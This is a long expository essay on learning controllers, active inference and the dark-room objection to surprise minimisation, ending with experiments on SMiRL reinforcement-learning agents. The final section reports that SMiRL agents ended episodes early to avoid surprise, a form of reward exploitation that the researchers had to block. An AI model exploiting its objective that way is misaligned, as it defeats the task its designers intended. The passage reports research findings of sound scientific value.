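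With the same settings, the controller learned to follow the wave in all three environments. Over the last 100 steps, the error between input and target was 0.0006 in the environment that settled, 0.0046 in the one that oscillated and 0.0017 in the one that diverged.

The first few hundred steps were erratic in every case, because the network was acting before it could predict. Galtier reports that this early phase sometimes pushes an environment into a state from which the network cannot recover. The network can also fail when an environment diverges faster than the network learns. If the initial prediction weights are too small, g is close to zero, and dividing by it produces very large actions. The three successes show that the method can work, but Galtier gives no success rate over many random environments.

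The diverging environment also showed that the network could control its input without controlling the environment. The input followed the sine wave, but the five neurons behind it, which the controller could not observe, kept diverging. This was possible because a weighted sum can stay small while its parts grow, just as 1,000,001 minus 1,000,000 is 1. The network's own two measures showed no problem until rounding errors began to disturb the control. Eventually the numbers became too large for the simulation. Galtier says that preventing this would require giving the network the hidden neurons to control as well.

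### Delayed effects and the heating tank

The original network failed in environments where an action takes several steps to show its effect, because it calculates actions using g, which describes only the next prediction.

Galtier fixed this by adding a third read-out that predicts the input a chosen number of steps ahead. The network trains this read-out by storing its past reservoir states and learning to predict the current input from an earlier state. Motor learning then makes this longer-range prediction match the target. The third read-out does not feed back into the reservoir.

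One test used an oscillating system with two variables, but the network received only one of them as input. Each action pushed both variables up, and the hidden variable in turn pushed the input down. According to the system's equations, one unit of action raises the input by 0.1 on the next step but lowers it by about 0.08 twenty steps later, so a controller that looks only one step ahead would push in the wrong direction for the longer term. The network controlled the system when it looked 20 steps ahead. It also controlled a random network that received each action 50 steps late when it looked 55 steps ahead, although learning took about 4,000 steps instead of 1,500.

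The hardest test was a simulated heating tank. Cold water flows into the tank, warms up and leaves through a tube, and a sensor at the far end of the tube measures its temperature. The controller sets the flow rate. A faster flow lowers the temperature and shortens the delay before the sensor registers the change, so the delay depends on the controller's action.

The network failed when it started from random weights. An existing method, the double reservoir architecture, could control the tank without special preparation. It uses two reservoirs with identical weights, one to learn which actions led to which results and the other to act. Galtier recorded 3,000 steps of that controller's inputs and actions and trained his network to reproduce them. After this training, the network's behaviour still differed greatly from the controller's, but it was close enough for learning to succeed from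 there.

Both controllers then ran for 50,000 steps. The double reservoir learned faster, but its performance slowly declined. The ideomotor network learned more slowly but kept improving, and its final performance was slightly worse than the double reservoir's best. Galtier had not tuned either one carefully, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. But the need for a second controller weakens his description of the network as one that "blindly learns to control an unknown environment".

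Other controllers that learn while they act have the same weakness. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) proposes a way to control linear systems with unknown properties. It notes that existing methods that act on their current best estimates need either very small initial errors or a starting policy that keeps the system stable.

### A lamp and two rules for choosing an action

Galtier did not test whether his network drifts towards inputs that are easy to predict. The claim that it has no general tendency to do so is an inference from its equations, and the example of a lamp with a dial is enough to work through the reasoning.

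When an agent turns a lamp's dial to *a*, the lamp gives 2*a* units of light. The agent is not given this rule. It predicts *ka* units, where *k* starts at 1. Its target is 4 units.

An agent that minimises motor error, as the network does, picks *a* = 4, because it then predicts 4 units of light. The lamp gives 8 units. The motor error is zero, but the prediction is wrong by 4, so perceptive learning corrects *k* to 2. The agent now picks *a* = 2 and gets 4 units.

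Suppose instead that the agent chooses its action to minimise prediction error. The size of that error is |2*a* − *ka*|, which is |*a*| while *k* is 1. The agent picks *a* = 0 and correctly predicts darkness every time. It never learns the correct value of *k*, because at *a* = 0 it would predict no light whatever the value of *k*.

| Rule for the action | *k* | Action | Predicted light | Actual light | Prediction error | Motor error |
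|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise motor error, first attempt | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Minimise motor error, after correcting *k* | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimise prediction error | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The second agent ends up in a literal dark room, the outcome that critics of surprise minimisation expect. Its behaviour also keeps it from discovering that *k* is wrong, since only turning the lamp on would reveal the error.

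The second agent might escape if it learned *k* quickly enough. Suppose it starts with the lamp on and changes *a* and *k* in small steps, at equal rates, each in the direction that reduces the squared prediction error. If *e* = 2 − *k* is the error in its belief about the lamp, the squared prediction error is *a*²*e*², and these steps keep *a*² − *e*² constant. If the agent starts at *a* = 0.6 with *k* = 1, this difference is −0.64, and it ends with the lamp off and *k* stuck at 1.2. If it starts at *a* = 1.25 with the same *k*, the difference is about 0.56. It then learns the correct value of *k* while the lamp is still on, but stops at *a* = 0.75, which gives 1.5 units of light. Once *k* is correct, every action has a prediction error of zero, so moving towards 4 would not reduce the error.

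Minimising prediction error can therefore leave the agent in the dark or in the light, depending on where it starts and regardless of the target. Holding the prediction at 4, as a prior preference does in active inference, would avoid this.

### What keeps the target-matching agent honest

The first agent succeeds partly because only the actual light changes *k* and only the target changes the action. If motor error could also change *k*, the agent could leave the dial at 1 and raise *k* to 4. It would then predict 4 units of light while getting 2. Galtier's network keeps the two kinds of learning separate because the target does not appear in the rule for P.

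The predictor must also keep learning. If *k* stayed at 1, the agent would go on choosing *a* = 4 and producing twice the target amount of light, with a motor error of zero.

The action must also have some effect. If someone unplugs the lamp, the agent predicts 4 units, gets none and lowers *k*. If it halves *k* each time, it turns the dial to 4, then 8, then 16. This escalation is the opposite of withdrawing to a dark room, but it may be more dangerous in a machine with a powerful motor. The penalty on large weights in Galtier's network should restrain it, though he did not test this case.

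Whether the first agent learns *k* also depends on the target. If the target is zero, the agent leaves the lamp off, gets no light and never learns *k*, like the second agent. The first agent has done what its designer asked, but it would make a mistake if the target later changed.

*Control and Identification in Least-Squares Self-Tuning Regulation with Unknown Input Gain* (Liu, 2026) proves that this combination of good control and failed learning can occur in a standard engineering method. The self-tuning regulator, which Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark introduced in 1973, estimates the properties of a linear system by least squares. It then picks the action whose predicted output equals the target, so its motor error is zero at every step. If the only unknown is how strongly the action affects the output, and the target is always zero, the regulator never acts and its estimate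 never changes.

Liu's results for other targets and systems are encouraging. His main theorem covers every target that stays within fixed limits. In the long run, the regulator's average squared error is as small as it would be if the system's properties were known. If at least two properties are unknown, its estimates of all of them also converge to the true values. The regulator doesn't need to experiment deliberately, because random disturbances in the system provide the variation from which it learns.

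Some of the theorem's conditions correspond to failures of Galtier's network. The theorem excludes systems in which holding the output on target requires ever larger actions. It also requires that the estimated strength of the action never be exactly zero, because the regulator divides by that estimate. Liu gives an example with disturbances of −1, 0 or 1 in which the estimate reaches zero with probability at least 2/9, leaving the regulator unable to choose an action. The theorem does not apply to Galtier's network, which has a nonlinear reservoir and forgets old data, but it does show that acting greedily to match a target can work reliably in a large class of simpler systems.

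Liu also ran simulations showing how much the target affects learning. He gave the regulator an unstable system and ran it for a million steps with 200 sequences of disturbances. Its typical error in estimating the overall scale of the system's properties fell to about 0.08% with a constant target of 1, but was still about 9% with a target of zero. Control was accurate in both cases, because with a target of zero the regulator needs only the ratio between the properties, which it learned equally well with either target. In Galtier's experiments on random environments, the target was a moving wave, which forced the network to keep varying its actions, and the network might have learned less with a constant target.

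### When a wrong model survives

A false belief can also survive when the target is not zero. Suppose daylight adds 1 unit to the lamp's light, so the total is 2*a* + 1, but the agent believes it is *a* + 2.5. With a target of 4, the agent picks *a* = 1.5 and predicts 4 units, which is how much light the room has. The agent is wrong about both the lamp and the daylight, but its prediction error is zero, so it doesn't correct either belief.

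This mistake does no harm while the target stays the same. If both errors are zero, the bound guarantees that the input is on target, even if the model is wrong about actions the agent does not take. If the target rises to 6, the agent picks *a* = 3.5 and gets 8 units, and it can use the error to improve its model.

That protection depends on predicting the same quantity the agent is supposed to control. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study decision makers for whom the two differ. A physician, for example, might adjust a drug's dose while learning how strongly patients respond to it. After each result, the decision maker updates an estimate of the response and then chooses as if the estimate were exact. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate can settle permanently on a wrong value, because the resulting choice provides no information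 about the response. The predictions then look accurate, but the choice may be poor.

A similar problem can arise when a controller has to limit its effort as well as its errors. Suppose a quantity *x* becomes *x* + *u* after an action *u*, and the controller always picks *u* = −*x*/2, so *x* halves at every step. A model in which *x* becomes 0.75*x* + 0.5*u* also predicts that *x* will halve, though it gives the action only half its true effect. While the controller follows this rule, no amount of data can distinguish the two models. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) shows that the same ambiguity arises under any fixed rule that makes the action proportional to the state, and that the best action can differ between the models that the data cannot distinguish. Liu's regulator avoids this ambiguity because its rule changes with its estimates, although the information it needs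 may accumulate very slowly.

According to Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, least squares tends to settle on pessimistic models, in which the lowest achievable cost is higher than it really is. The bedroom machine whose model gave the heater no effect never collected the data that would have corrected the model. A machine whose model overstated the heater's effect would turn the heater on and soon collect data showing the error. Campi and Kumar therefore add a mild preference for models with a lower achievable cost. The preference grows over time, but slowly enough that the data can still outweigh it. They prove that a controller with this preference reaches the lowest possible long-run cost if the system's properties lie within known limits.

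The more common remedy is to add small random changes to the actions, so that the agent can learn from the data what its actions do. Each random change moves the agent away from the action it currently estimates to be best, so designers usually reduce the changes over time. In the lamp example, occasional random turns of the dial would let even the agent that minimises prediction error learn the correct value of *k*, but it would still have no reason to produce 4 units of light.

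Keskin and Zeevi prove that a decision maker can also avoid getting stuck, without deliberate experiments, by forgetting older data and basing its estimates on a suitably chosen stretch of recent data. Galtier's network forgets too, but at a fixed rate, which he chose to reduce the influence of outdated behaviour. The proof covers a method that adapts the length of its memory, so it supports his method only indirectly.

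*Autonomous Identification and Goal-Directed Invocation of Event-Predictive Behavioral Primitives* (Gumbsch, Butz and Martius, 2019) describes a later robot learner, based partly on the ideomotor principle, that separates exploration from the pursuit of goals. A separate controller moves two simulated robots with different bodies. It changes its own connections according to how the robot's sensor readings vary together over time, which produces rhythmic movements such as crawling. Meanwhile, a set of small networks learns to predict the movements and their effects on the sensors. A sudden rise in prediction error indicates that the robot has begun a different kind of movement, so the system switches to another predictor or creates a new one.

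When the robot later receives a goal, the system turns off the exploring controller and uses the predictors to plan. Because the exploring controller is not trained to reduce prediction error, the robot gains nothing by keeping still while it learns what its body can do.

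## The dark-room argument and the replies to it

The lamp agent that minimised prediction error could end up in the dark with perfect forecasts. According to predictive processing, a family of theories in psychology and neuroscience, the brain's main task is also to minimise prediction error. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends the idea to all living things, which on this account stay alive by avoiding surprise. Critics reply that the best way to avoid surprise would be to sit in a dark, silent room.

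In 1992 the mathematician David Mumford compared perfect prediction of the world to Nirvana, a state in which "nothing surprises you". *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) traces the dark-room objection to this remark, though Mumford did not mean it as one. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) debates the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

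### The argument

1. Agents act only to minimise surprise.
2. A dark, unchanging room offers less surprise than anywhere else.
3. Agents should therefore look for such a room and stay there.
4. People and most other animals do nothing of the kind.

If the fourth statement is true, at least one of the two premises is false. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, separates this argument from two related complaints. The first is that even an agent that expects something livelier than a dark room might have no reason to play, explore or take advantage of good luck. The second is that if defenders of the theory can credit an agent with any expectations they like, the theory may be compatible with anything the agent could do.

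One reply is to give up the first premise and suggest that minimising surprise may explain only some behaviour, while a separate process learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. An agent with both would leave the room to look for food. Sims points out that this answers all three complaints but abandons the aim of explaining perception and action by a single principle. Some theorists propose that the predictive model decides when the trial-and-error process takes over. Sims argues that minimising surprise then still controls behaviour, so these theorists need another answer to the argument.

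Most defenders reject the second premise instead.

### Variational free energy

An agent usually can't calculate how surprising an observation is. The probability of an observation is a sum over everything that might have caused it, and *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* explains that an agent would have to consider every possible state of its environment. The free-energy principle therefore uses a substitute, variational free energy, which the agent can calculate from its own beliefs:

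F = Σ q(s) log [q(s) / p(o, s)]

Here *o* is the observation, *s* is a possible hidden cause, and the sum runs over all the causes. The model gives p(o, s), the probability that this cause and this observation occur together. The agent's current belief about the cause is q(s). The same quantity can be written as two terms:

F = −log p(o) + Σ q(s) log [q(s) / p(s | o)]

The first term is the surprise. The second, called a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's belief is from p(s | o), the belief it would hold if it reasoned perfectly from its model. This divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and the two are equal when the agent's belief matches p(s | o).

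Suppose an agent walks into a dark kitchen. Its model gives a probability of 3/16 to darkness with the switch off and 1/16 to darkness from a power cut, so darkness has a probability of 1/4 and carries 2 bits of surprise. If the agent considers the two causes equally likely, its free energy is about 2.21 bits. If it works out that the switch is three times as likely to be the cause, its free energy falls to 2 bits. The agent can't lower it further by thinking, but it can turn on the light. Light has a probability of 3/4, so seeing it carries only about 0.42 bits of surprise.

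*Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) describes a second quantity, expected free energy, which an agent uses to compare plans according to what it might observe in the future.

Replacing surprise with free energy does not answer the dark-room argument. If an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 1 and the agent reasons perfectly, the agent's free energy in the dark is zero. The agent in the kitchen turns on the light only because its model assigns a high probability to the kitchen being lit.

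### Surprise relative to a model

In his main reply, in the 2012 conversation, Friston distinguishes H(s), the entropy of an agent's sensory input, from H(s | m), the average surprise of that input under the agent's model *m*. In a permanently dark kitchen, the input has zero entropy. But if the agent's model keeps giving darkness a probability of 1/4, each dark evening has a surprise of 2 bits. Friston compares this to the surprise of arriving at a football match and finding the stadium quiet and empty.

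On this view, each species expects the conditions in which it evolved. Animals that live in caves have bodies and brains suited to the dark. People expect food, company and movement, so a dark room would surprise them. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) therefore calls the dark-room problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

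People still make the argument. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated it in a recent book, and Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, answers it much as Friston did. Lundh also quotes Friston and colleagues' remark that the first thing a person does in a dark room is turn on the lights, because this resolves uncertainty about what is there.

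Friston's answer makes everything depend on the model, and Christopher Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, used four imaginary robots to show how much. Each robot is supposed to film a football match, each minimises surprise, and each sees a pink blob in the corner of its image:

- A robot that expects the colours of solid objects in a stadium moves about to get a sharper view of the blob, and crashes into a barrier.
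- A robot that judges colours by the statistics of the image itself finds blobs perfectly normal and does nothing.
- A robot that expects neighbouring pixels to form a texture wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- A robot that knows what people know recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Andy Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, replied that evolution or a designer would eliminate robots with unsuitable models. Friston added that for any environment, one model has the lowest average free energy, and that selection would favour it. Clark doubted this because a wood contains many kinds of animal, and none is the best. Friston answered that one could in principle rank the animals by their average surprise.

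Such a ranking might not favour the robot that films football well. The robot that expects blobs has very little surprise to reduce, but a designer would still throw it away because its videos are useless. The designer's choice depends on the videos' purpose, which the robots' average surprise does not measure.

### Hunger and decay

An obvious reply is that anyone who stays in a dark room will get hungry and thirsty. Defenders of predictive processing can count hunger and thirst as surprise, because the brain predicts signals from inside the body as well as from the eyes and ears. As Sims explains, if the brain predicts a normal level of blood sugar, a falling level produces prediction errors, and eating removes them.

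Klein objects that hunger is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die" (quoted in Sun and Firestone, 2020, *The Dark Room Problem*). A brain that learned to predict its own starvation would have no prediction error. Hunger could drive someone out of the room only if the brain kept predicting a full stomach despite all the evidence of an empty one.

Even the expectation of a healthy body would not explain most of what people do. In a later letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. An agent that expected only a healthy body would have no reason to leave, but most people would leave.

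Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, propose that a well-adapted agent would leave the dark room because physical disorder tends to increase, and so it expects any situation to become less reliable over time. The longer it stays in the dark, the less certain it is about its surroundings, until moving somewhere else looks safer.

This explains why an agent might leave a room that seems calm, but only if the agent keeps believing that conditions will get worse. In a well-maintained Homeostatic Room, every uneventful day is evidence that they will not, and an agent that learned from this evidence would become less inclined to leave. Fisher and Hohwy's explanation therefore needs a belief that persists despite contrary experience, as does the explanation from hunger.

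### Curiosity and expected free energy

Other defenders argue that an agent should accept some surprise now to avoid more later. Someone who explores the neighbourhood will have unexpected experiences, but will then be better at predicting what happens there. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) use this idea in *Curious Inferences* to reply to Sun and Firestone. They say that an agent that looks far enough ahead has to be curious, and that expected free energy captures this mathematically.

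One common way to write expected free energy for a plan is:

expected free energy = average surprise under the prior preferences − expected information gain

The agent calculates a plan's average surprise by weighting each outcome's surprise by how likely that outcome is if it follows the plan. The information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs about hidden causes to change. The agent picks the plan with the lowest total.

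Suppose an agent in a dark room thinks the canteen is equally likely to be open or closed. It can stay where it is or go out and read the sign on the canteen door. Its preferences assign a probability of 0.4 to seeing darkness, 0.3 to seeing an "open" sign and 0.3 to seeing a "closed" sign.

| Plan | Average surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Expected free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
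| Stay in the dark | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |
| Read the sign | 1.74 | 1 | 0.74 |

An agent that minimized only average surprise would stay in the dark. The information gain makes reading the sign the better plan, so curiosity gets this agent out of the room. Once it has read the sign, it has nothing more to learn there, and a second look would have an expected free energy of 1.74 bits. The agent therefore goes back to the dark until it has reason to think the sign has changed.

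Sun and Firestone make a similar point about people, who replay favourite songs and reread poems they know well, though this teaches them little. Some people with a terminal illness take the trip they have always wanted, although they will have little time to use what they learn. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of poetry or roller coasters. They also do not say how far ahead an agent looks. Sun and Firestone object that horizons of a day, a lifetime and the history of a species would each predict different behaviour, so a theory that leaves this open can fit almost any result.

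A more technical question is whether the information term follows from minimising surprise at all. Seth and colleagues say that it arises naturally from the mathematics and was not added for convenience. A few weeks earlier, three of the letter's four authors, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, had concluded in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) that expected free energy is not simply free energy in the future, and that the most natural way to extend variational free energy into the future discourages exploration.

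The canteen example shows part of the problem. After each possible observation, an agent that reasons perfectly has a free energy equal to its surprise. Its average future free energy is therefore 1.32 bits for staying and 1.74 for reading the sign, so it stays in. Getting the figure of 0.74 requires subtracting the information gain. That may be reasonable, since information is often useful, but the wish to avoid surprise is not enough to justify it.

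Schwartenbeck and colleagues had derived a related term in a different way. Their agent compares two sets of probabilities, one for the outcomes a plan is likely to bring and one for the outcomes the agent wants, and minimises the divergence between them. They show that the value of a plan then has two parts:

value = entropy of the likely outcomes + expected utility

The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability, or its surprise with the sign reversed. An agent that strongly prefers one outcome aims for it, while an agent that likes several about equally tries to visit them all. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest this is why people care more about variety when they buy chocolate bars than when they buy cars.

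In the canteen example, this formula gives the same ranking as expected free energy, because the sign has an entropy of 1 bit and also provides 1 bit of information. The two formulas differ when an outcome is unpredictable but uninformative. If the sign showed "open" or "closed" at random, Schwartenbeck and colleagues' agent would still value the variety, while an agent seeking information would have no reason to look. Their entropy term comes from minimising a divergence. Minimising average surprise alone would leave only the expected utility, and the agent would always choose its most preferred outcome.

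Whether an agent stays in a dark room depends partly on its preferences, even in accounts that credit curiosity for making it leave. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* states that expected free energy "elegantly solves the dark-room problem", but the reason it gives is that people do not expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, although a bat might. In the canteen example, the agent would stay in the room despite its curiosity if its preferences gave darkness a probability of 0.9.

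### Can a goal be a kind of belief?

In everyday explanations, a person drinks water because they want to quench their thirst and believe water will do it. In predictive processing, a prediction replaces both the want and the belief. The person predicts that they are drinking, then drinks to make the prediction true. As with the raised arm, giving up the prediction would also remove the error, and Sun and Firestone point out that this would usually be easier than finding water.

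One solution is that some predictions can't change. Perhaps everyone is born with a fixed prediction that they drink when thirsty. But people refuse water when they learn it is contaminated, or when they are on a religious fast or hunger strike. One could add these exceptions to the prediction, but nobody is born knowing about religious fasts. With enough exceptions, the prediction would describe what people do without explaining it.

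In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply that an agent acts to fulfil the predictions it holds with high precision and revises the others when they fail. A hunger striker, for example, temporarily holds political expectations with higher precision than expectations about the body. A child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics may work to make it true, but after enough poor results she will revise the prediction, which then changes from a goal to an ordinary belief.

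Van de Cruys and colleagues describe the predictions that drive action as optimistic, but add that this optimism has to stay within limits. A patient who confidently expects relief from a placebo may feel less pain, but one who expects too much is soon disappointed and becomes less confident about the next treatment.

Sun and Firestone answer that an optimistic prediction is roughly a prediction that one will get what one wants. For most people that includes a feast with friends, but for a hermit it might be a day of solitary meditation. Defenders of the theory therefore need to know what an agent desires before they can call its prediction optimistic, but they had hoped to do without desires. Fisher and Hohwy, who support the free-energy principle, also dislike this use of the word. An agent that expected to sit in the dark would be just as "optimistic" when it looked for a dark room.

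Pessimistic predictions are a harder case for the idea that people act to make their predictions come true. Suppose someone on the way to a party predicts that they will drink too much. They might bring less cash or ask friends to keep an eye on them. But if the idea were right, they should drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, should encourage them. Similarly, people who expect a stock-market crash do not usually try to cause one.

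Active inference can handle the party example mathematically. Schwartenbeck and colleagues' formula separates the probabilities of what will happen under a plan from the probabilities that represent what the agent wants. The guest can therefore predict heavy drinking if they bring plenty of cash, prefer a sober evening, and choose to bring less. But a forecast that changes with the plan and a preference that stays the same are very much like a belief and a desire. Although both are probabilities, they play different roles in the calculation, and an agent that confused them would behave badly.

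Lundh, who is sympathetic to active inference, has a similar doubt. He accepts that all organisms value certain conditions and act to reach them, but finds it strange to say that a bacterium believes those conditions are likely. He also holds that a statement about how things should be can't be reduced to one about how they are.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, used a simulated agent to study the paradox. They blame it mainly on the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. Lundh quotes an example from a textbook on active inference that helps to explain why accuracy could be a mistake. A driver who wants to travel at 90 miles an hour watches the speedometer and presses the pedal whenever the reading falls. On a steep hill, an accurate model would predict that the car will slow down. If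 the driver adopted that prediction, there would be no error to correct, and the car would slow down. Predicting 90 is useful because the driver keeps to that prediction even when it is wrong, and so presses the pedal to correct the error.

In control engineering, a value that a system acts to reach is called a reference or set point, and it doesn't have to be an accurate forecast. The target in Galtier's network is one example. If prior preferences are set points, an agent has no general reason to prefer a dark room. But we still need to explain where the set points come from, and calling them predictions doesn't help.

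Klein also doubts that an agent driven only by prediction errors could act in time. In an unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing* (2020), he imagines opening the front door and finding an elephant inside. If the error signal indicates only that a guess is wrong, the brain may have to try many guesses before it reaches "elephant". If the signal describes the full difference between the guess and the elephant, it needs as much capacity as describing the elephant itself. Klein accepts that signalling only errors works well for some tasks, such as learning to represent typical scenes. But someone facing a lion needs an answer quickly, and he thinks defenders of the theory have to show that a real brain could produce that answer in time using only error signals.

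### The charge of triviality

Sun and Firestone compare the appeal to an agent's expectations with a famous failure in psychology. B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement, or reward, explains all behaviour. Noam Chomsky objected that people talk to themselves and play music in private, when nobody rewards them. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that if any activity can count as its own reward, saying that people do something because it is rewarding explains nothing.

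Sun and Firestone see the same danger in saying that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will. The claim is either false, because people make no such prediction, or true only in a sense that would fit any behaviour. In that sense, one could also say that people dance because they predict they won't stand still, and that they give to charity because they predict good deeds.

Friston accepts part of this charge. In the 2012 conversation, he says that creatures suited to dark rooms can exist only if they can survive there, and that the tautology is deliberate. He compares it to natural selection, where the fittest organisms are those that survive. But he argues that free energy adds something by showing that any adaptive agent must infer the causes of what it senses. Klein replies that this is true but hardly controversial, since Leibniz was probably the last major philosopher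 to deny that adaptive action requires causal contact with the outside world.

A theory can be useful even if it can't be directly refuted. Sims notes that biologists treat natural selection as a real causal process even though its central idea can sound like a definition. Seth and colleagues call the free-energy principle a framework for producing testable hypotheses, such as predictions about where people will move their eyes. Sun and Firestone respond that one can still test some supporters' claim that the framework explains everything about the mind.

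Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that ordinary explanations can be just as circular. For example, saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable explains little. They think their theory can do better because it also explains how people learn their goals. Once researchers specify an organism's body, environment and initial expectations, the theory should predict everything else, including when the organism will act and when it will change its mind.

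This is a good answer for any model whose preferences the researcher writes down in advance. For example, we can predict from the kitchen agent's preferences that it will turn on the light, and that prediction could be wrong. The charge of triviality is much stronger when someone watches a person leave a room and then adds an expectation to explain it. Many examples in the debate, including dancing and charity, are of this kind.

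### Fixed preferences and drifting preferences

The dark-room argument fails against an agent whose preferences are fixed independently of what it experiences. Schwartenbeck and colleagues design such an agent and state that its goals do not depend on sensory input. However long it stays in the dark, it continues to treat darkness as surprising, so it does not come to prefer the dark by getting used to it. It may still behave badly if its preferences are poor or its forecasts are wrong.

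An agent that learns its preferences from its observations is more vulnerable. Suppose the kitchen agent sets the probability of light by counting evenings. It starts with an assumed count of three lit evenings and one dark one, which gives darkness the same probability of 1/4 as before. After a three-evening power cut, the count is three lit evenings and four dark ones, so darkness carries about 0.81 bits of surprise and light about 1.22. When the power returns, the agent leaves the light off, and each further dark evening strengthens its preference for darkness. An agent with fixed preferences would have turned the light on as soon as the power returned.

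Real organisms probably have preferences of both kinds. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that some expectations about the body are innate and very precise. But they also say that repeating an action can make an expectation more precise, as happens with habits, and that people often infer their values from what they have done. On that account, someone who has spent a year indoors might come to see themselves as a person who stays in.

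Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw raised this problem in 2012 by asking whether someone who had been poor all their life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because being rich would be so unfamiliar. Sims suggests that a deeper expectation of having food and resources would outweigh the experience of poverty. This reply is plausible, but it works only because that expectation has not adapted to a lifetime of evidence.

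Drifting preferences can also lead to self-confirming behaviour. Fisher and Hohwy point out that agents look for observations that confirm their beliefs, so a bias can last longer than the evidence justifies.

Designers of artificial agents can choose between the two kinds of preference. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, the agent first explores with preferences that come from its own world model, and the designers then give it a task. Without a task, its preferences would continue to depend on what it had learned to expect.

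## Artificial agents rewarded for unsurprising observations

An agent whose preferences drift towards whatever it experiences could come to prefer a dark room. Since 2019, researchers have trained many agents that are rewarded only for familiar observations. Some learned to play video games well, and others stood still.

### How SMiRL works

Berseth and colleagues designed SMiRL for agents that receive no reward for completing a task. After each step, the agent's reward is

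r(s) = log p(s)

Here *s* is the state the agent has just reached, and *p* is a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible state. In the basic version, the agent begins each episode with a new model and refits it after every step to the states seen so far. The agent therefore receives more reward for reaching states similar to those it has already seen in the episode.

In Tetris, the density model records the fraction of the episode in which a block has filled each square of the board. An empty square is therefore surprising if it is usually full. The surprise of the whole board is the sum of the surprises of its squares.

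The same board can be familiar in one episode and strange in another, so an agent couldn't predict its reward from the board alone. Berseth and colleagues therefore also give the policy the density model's parameters and the number of steps so far. The reward then depends only on the policy's inputs, as standard reinforcement learning requires. The agent can also learn to plan for changes in its own model. For example, a new place is surprising at first but becomes less so with each step the agent spends there.

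Berseth and colleagues expected this reward to produce useful skills only in what they call unstable environments, where disruptive events keep creating new situations even if the agent does nothing purposeful. Tetris is unstable because pieces keep falling, and a careless player soon has a jumbled board. In a stable environment, little happens unless the agent causes it, so the agent can avoid surprise without learning anything.

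### Tetris, falling robots and a haunted house

After 3,000 rounds of training on a small Tetris board, SMiRL agents played without losing, matching agents trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Clearing rows keeps the pile low and the board familiar. Agents trained to seek novelty built ever more varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell. In the shooting game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs.

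Berseth and colleagues also tested a simulated two-legged robot. In episodes that began with it sliding towards a cliff, it learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. It learned to stay on a pedestal while the simulation pushed it and threw boxes at it. On a platform moving backwards at one metre per second, it learned to jump forward, but it walked well only when the researchers added a reward for novelty.

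In the haunted house, enemies chase the agent through a maze. They can't enter a safe room on the far side, but the doors leading to it move between episodes, so the agent has to search for them. A fully trained agent accepts more surprise early in the episode and experiences much less once it is in the safe room. This supports the claim that an agent avoiding surprise over a long period should sometimes explore. However, agents trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room. They learned to reach it only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for going to rarely visited locations.

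SMiRL agents also found an easier way to avoid surprise, which was to end episodes early. In Doom, they did this as soon as possible because the next episode began in a similar scene. In Tetris, they quickly stacked pieces into a single tower and lost. Berseth and colleagues prevented this by making the Doom player invulnerable and by continuing the Tetris episode after a lost game, so that the agent still experienced the sudden change in the board. The agents' good play in these two games therefore depends partly on the researchers preventing early endings. The robot relied less on this, since it still learned to avoid falls on the cliff and pedestal when every episode had the same length.

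### Measuring instability

Berseth and colleagues estimated how unstable an environment is by comparing the entropy of the states that three agents encountered. One used SMiRL, one acted at random, and one used random network distillation (RND), which rewards observations unlike those the agent has seen before. They subtracted the random agent's entropy from that of each of the other two, then added the two differences. A negative total, or entropy gap, means that an agent can lower entropy below the random agent's level by more than it can raise it above that level.

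| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The last five games come from the Atari collection, a common test for reinforcement learning. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games because they lack a clear negative gap. But the gap combines how much SMiRL lowers entropy with how much RND raises it. SMiRL lowered entropy more in Gravitar than in Tetris, and Gravitar's gap is positive only because RND raised entropy even more. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee good play. In Assault, the SMiRL agent shot well but hid at the left of the screen while doing so.

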